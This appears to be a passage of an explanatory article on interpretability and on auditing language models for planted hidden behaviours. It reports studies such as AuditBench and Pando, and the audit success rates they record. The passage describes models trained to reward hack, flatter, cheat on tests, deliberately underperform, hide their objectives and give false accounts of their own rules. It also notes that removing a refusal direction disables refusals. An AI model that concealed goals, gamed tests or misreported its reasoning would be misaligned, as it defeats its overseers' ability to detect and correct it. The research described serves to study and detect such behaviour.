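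Sparse autoencoders are the team's main example of what went wrong. The team spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how much accuracy any practical use required. It learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, which was mostly false. The team still finds autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

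This approach makes failure easier to notice, but the choice of task matters a great deal. The team warns that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by spotting statements like "I should lie now", yet miss real deception. A later forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, calls the programme's appeal real but its reasoning "quietly broken". It contrasts measuring success on chosen tasks with the older bet that understanding networks will be useful in ways nobody can predict.

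The post has a point, because a method can improve a score without anyone learning why. But the team also accepts tasks that test understanding directly. For example, if a model's refusals depend on one direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. Research with no immediate use can also produce predictions like this, so requiring testable results doesn't have to exclude it.

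### Searching for planted behaviours

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to pursue, and conceal, an objective related to reward hacking, which means getting a high training score without doing what the developers wanted. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

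That success doesn't show whether access to the internals was necessary. The study's techniques included sparse autoencoders, but also prompting methods that don't require access to activations. Four teams are too few to compare the tools, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the search. Another 2025 experiment gives more reason to think internal access is needed. Taylor and colleagues found that prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

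To compare tools on a larger scale, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The team then trained each version not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. This produced 56 models.

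The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could always chat with the model. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any was right. The table shows how some extra tools affected the investigator's success.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues ordinary text outside the chat format | 58.0% with automated prompts |
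| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% with automated prompts |
| Prefilling: the investigator writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% with automated prompts |
| The same three tools without automated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations, but they succeeded only when another AI model generated a wide range of prompts for them. Without this help, the investigator often used the tools badly or not at all, so the result depends on the investigator's skill as well as the tools. Customers may also lack access to these tools, because a chat website might not let them write the start of an answer or turn off the chat format.

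Internal tools helped with some models. When models had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confessing, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One such model was biased against AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone, in 8 when it could also see sparse autoencoder features, and in 15 with automated text completion, so the sparse autoencoder features were useful but not necessary.

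Steering towards honesty did harm because the models often claimed faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. In other cases the investigator had good evidence but failed to interpret it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

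None of the tools helped much with the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. If future models hide their behaviour at least this well, neither group of tools offers much reassurance. However, the investigator was a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of both groups of tools.

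The comparison has other weaknesses. The automated prompts helped some black-box tools substantially, although the team also worked hard on filtering the output of the tools that use model internals. Text completion may have worked especially well on models trained on documents because it resembles that training. The results also include some behaviours that the team had used to develop its tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that a tool's measured benefit can vary with how researchers trained the models and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

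### When the model's own explanation is wrong

If a model will describe its hidden behaviour when asked in the right way, uncovering that behaviour with a tool that examines the model's internals may be weak evidence that the tool works. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in *Pando* to control for this. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Google's small Gemma-2-2B model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might break a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each input had ten named fields, and the rule used between one and four of them.

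A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, and a third learned to give a confident but false explanation based on other fields. The rest were not trained to explain themselves. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one extra tool, and then predicted the model's decisions on new inputs. The table shows the percentage of predictions the investigator got right.

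| Extra information | Models with no trained explanation | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP, an improved gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program searches for matching rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

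Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful; otherwise, RelP did. RelP estimates how strongly each input field influences the model's decision, while several other internal tools mostly showed which fields were in the input, whether or not the model used them.

The last row weakens the case for internal methods. For models with false explanations, a program that looked only at the ten decisions scored 78.5%, almost the same as RelP. The program had an unfair advantage because it started with the information that the rule was a decision tree (a set of simple yes-or-no checks). But the result shows that better reasoning about a model's answers can sometimes replace access to its internals.

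Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. If W is the tool's output, Y the model's decision on a new input X, D the decisions already seen and V the model's explanation, then

greatest possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here *I* is the information W gives about Y beyond what D, V and X already give. If *I* is 0.005 nats (a unit of information), an ideal investigator gains at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. That gain is zero if W adds nothing new. A real investigator may gain more, because the tool can reveal something they should have worked out from the answers but missed.

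The ten inputs were random, so the experiment doesn't show how well a skilled black-box auditor would do. An auditor who chose the inputs could change one field at a time and see whether the decision changed. The rules are also far simpler than most behaviour that worries people. Even so, with four relevant fields every method scored between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing.

Another experiment let the auditor choose its own questions. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) planted flaws in the outputs of 32 medical models, and a language model found them in 96% of runs without access to the models' internals. But many of the other problems it reported were not confirmed when checked. The unexpected relationships it reported between patients' data and the predictions held up in later patients no more often than those found by a simple statistical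 search. Testing from outside can therefore find real faults in such models, but someone has to separate them from the false alarms.

### Predicting, repairing and assuring

How much evidence an explanation needs depends on how people want to use it. An explanation used to predict failures only has to predict them more accurately than cheaper methods do on new cases. A hospital that already forecasts a model's errors from its own recent results has no reason to pay for a study of the model's internals unless the study would make those forecasts more accurate.

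Developers who repair a model need evidence that the fault is gone and that nothing else has become worse. An internal explanation can suggest where to intervene, but testing the repaired model matters more than having a complete explanation. Developers can discard a repair that fails, but they may miss a side effect they don't test for, as emergent misalignment showed.

Assuring other people that a model is safe is much harder, because the developer has to show that the model has no dangerous behaviours. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and an audit finds 58% of these behaviours and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 942 would pass, including 42 dangerous ones, so a model that passed would still have a 4.5% chance of being dangerous. If the audit found only 22%, the success rate for the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the chance would be 8%, only slightly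 below the 10% before the audit. Real audits also raise false alarms, and *AuditBench* can't be used to measure how often, because every model in it had a planted behaviour.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out in an essay on interpretability that the law sometimes requires an explanation of a decision, however well the model that made it performs. But a full account of the model's circuits might be of little use to the person affected by the decision.

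It may not be possible to fully understand the most powerful systems. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Wiblin also says that we can't tell which models, if any, we should trust to operate military equipment autonomously. In the interview, Nanda recommends combining many methods, including simple probes, that each add some confidence.

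Two audits that each find 58% of hidden behaviours will together miss about 18% if their misses are independent, but 42% if they always miss the same ones. *AuditBench* suggests that misses tend to overlap, since the models that were hardest to expose by chatting were also hard to expose with every other tool.
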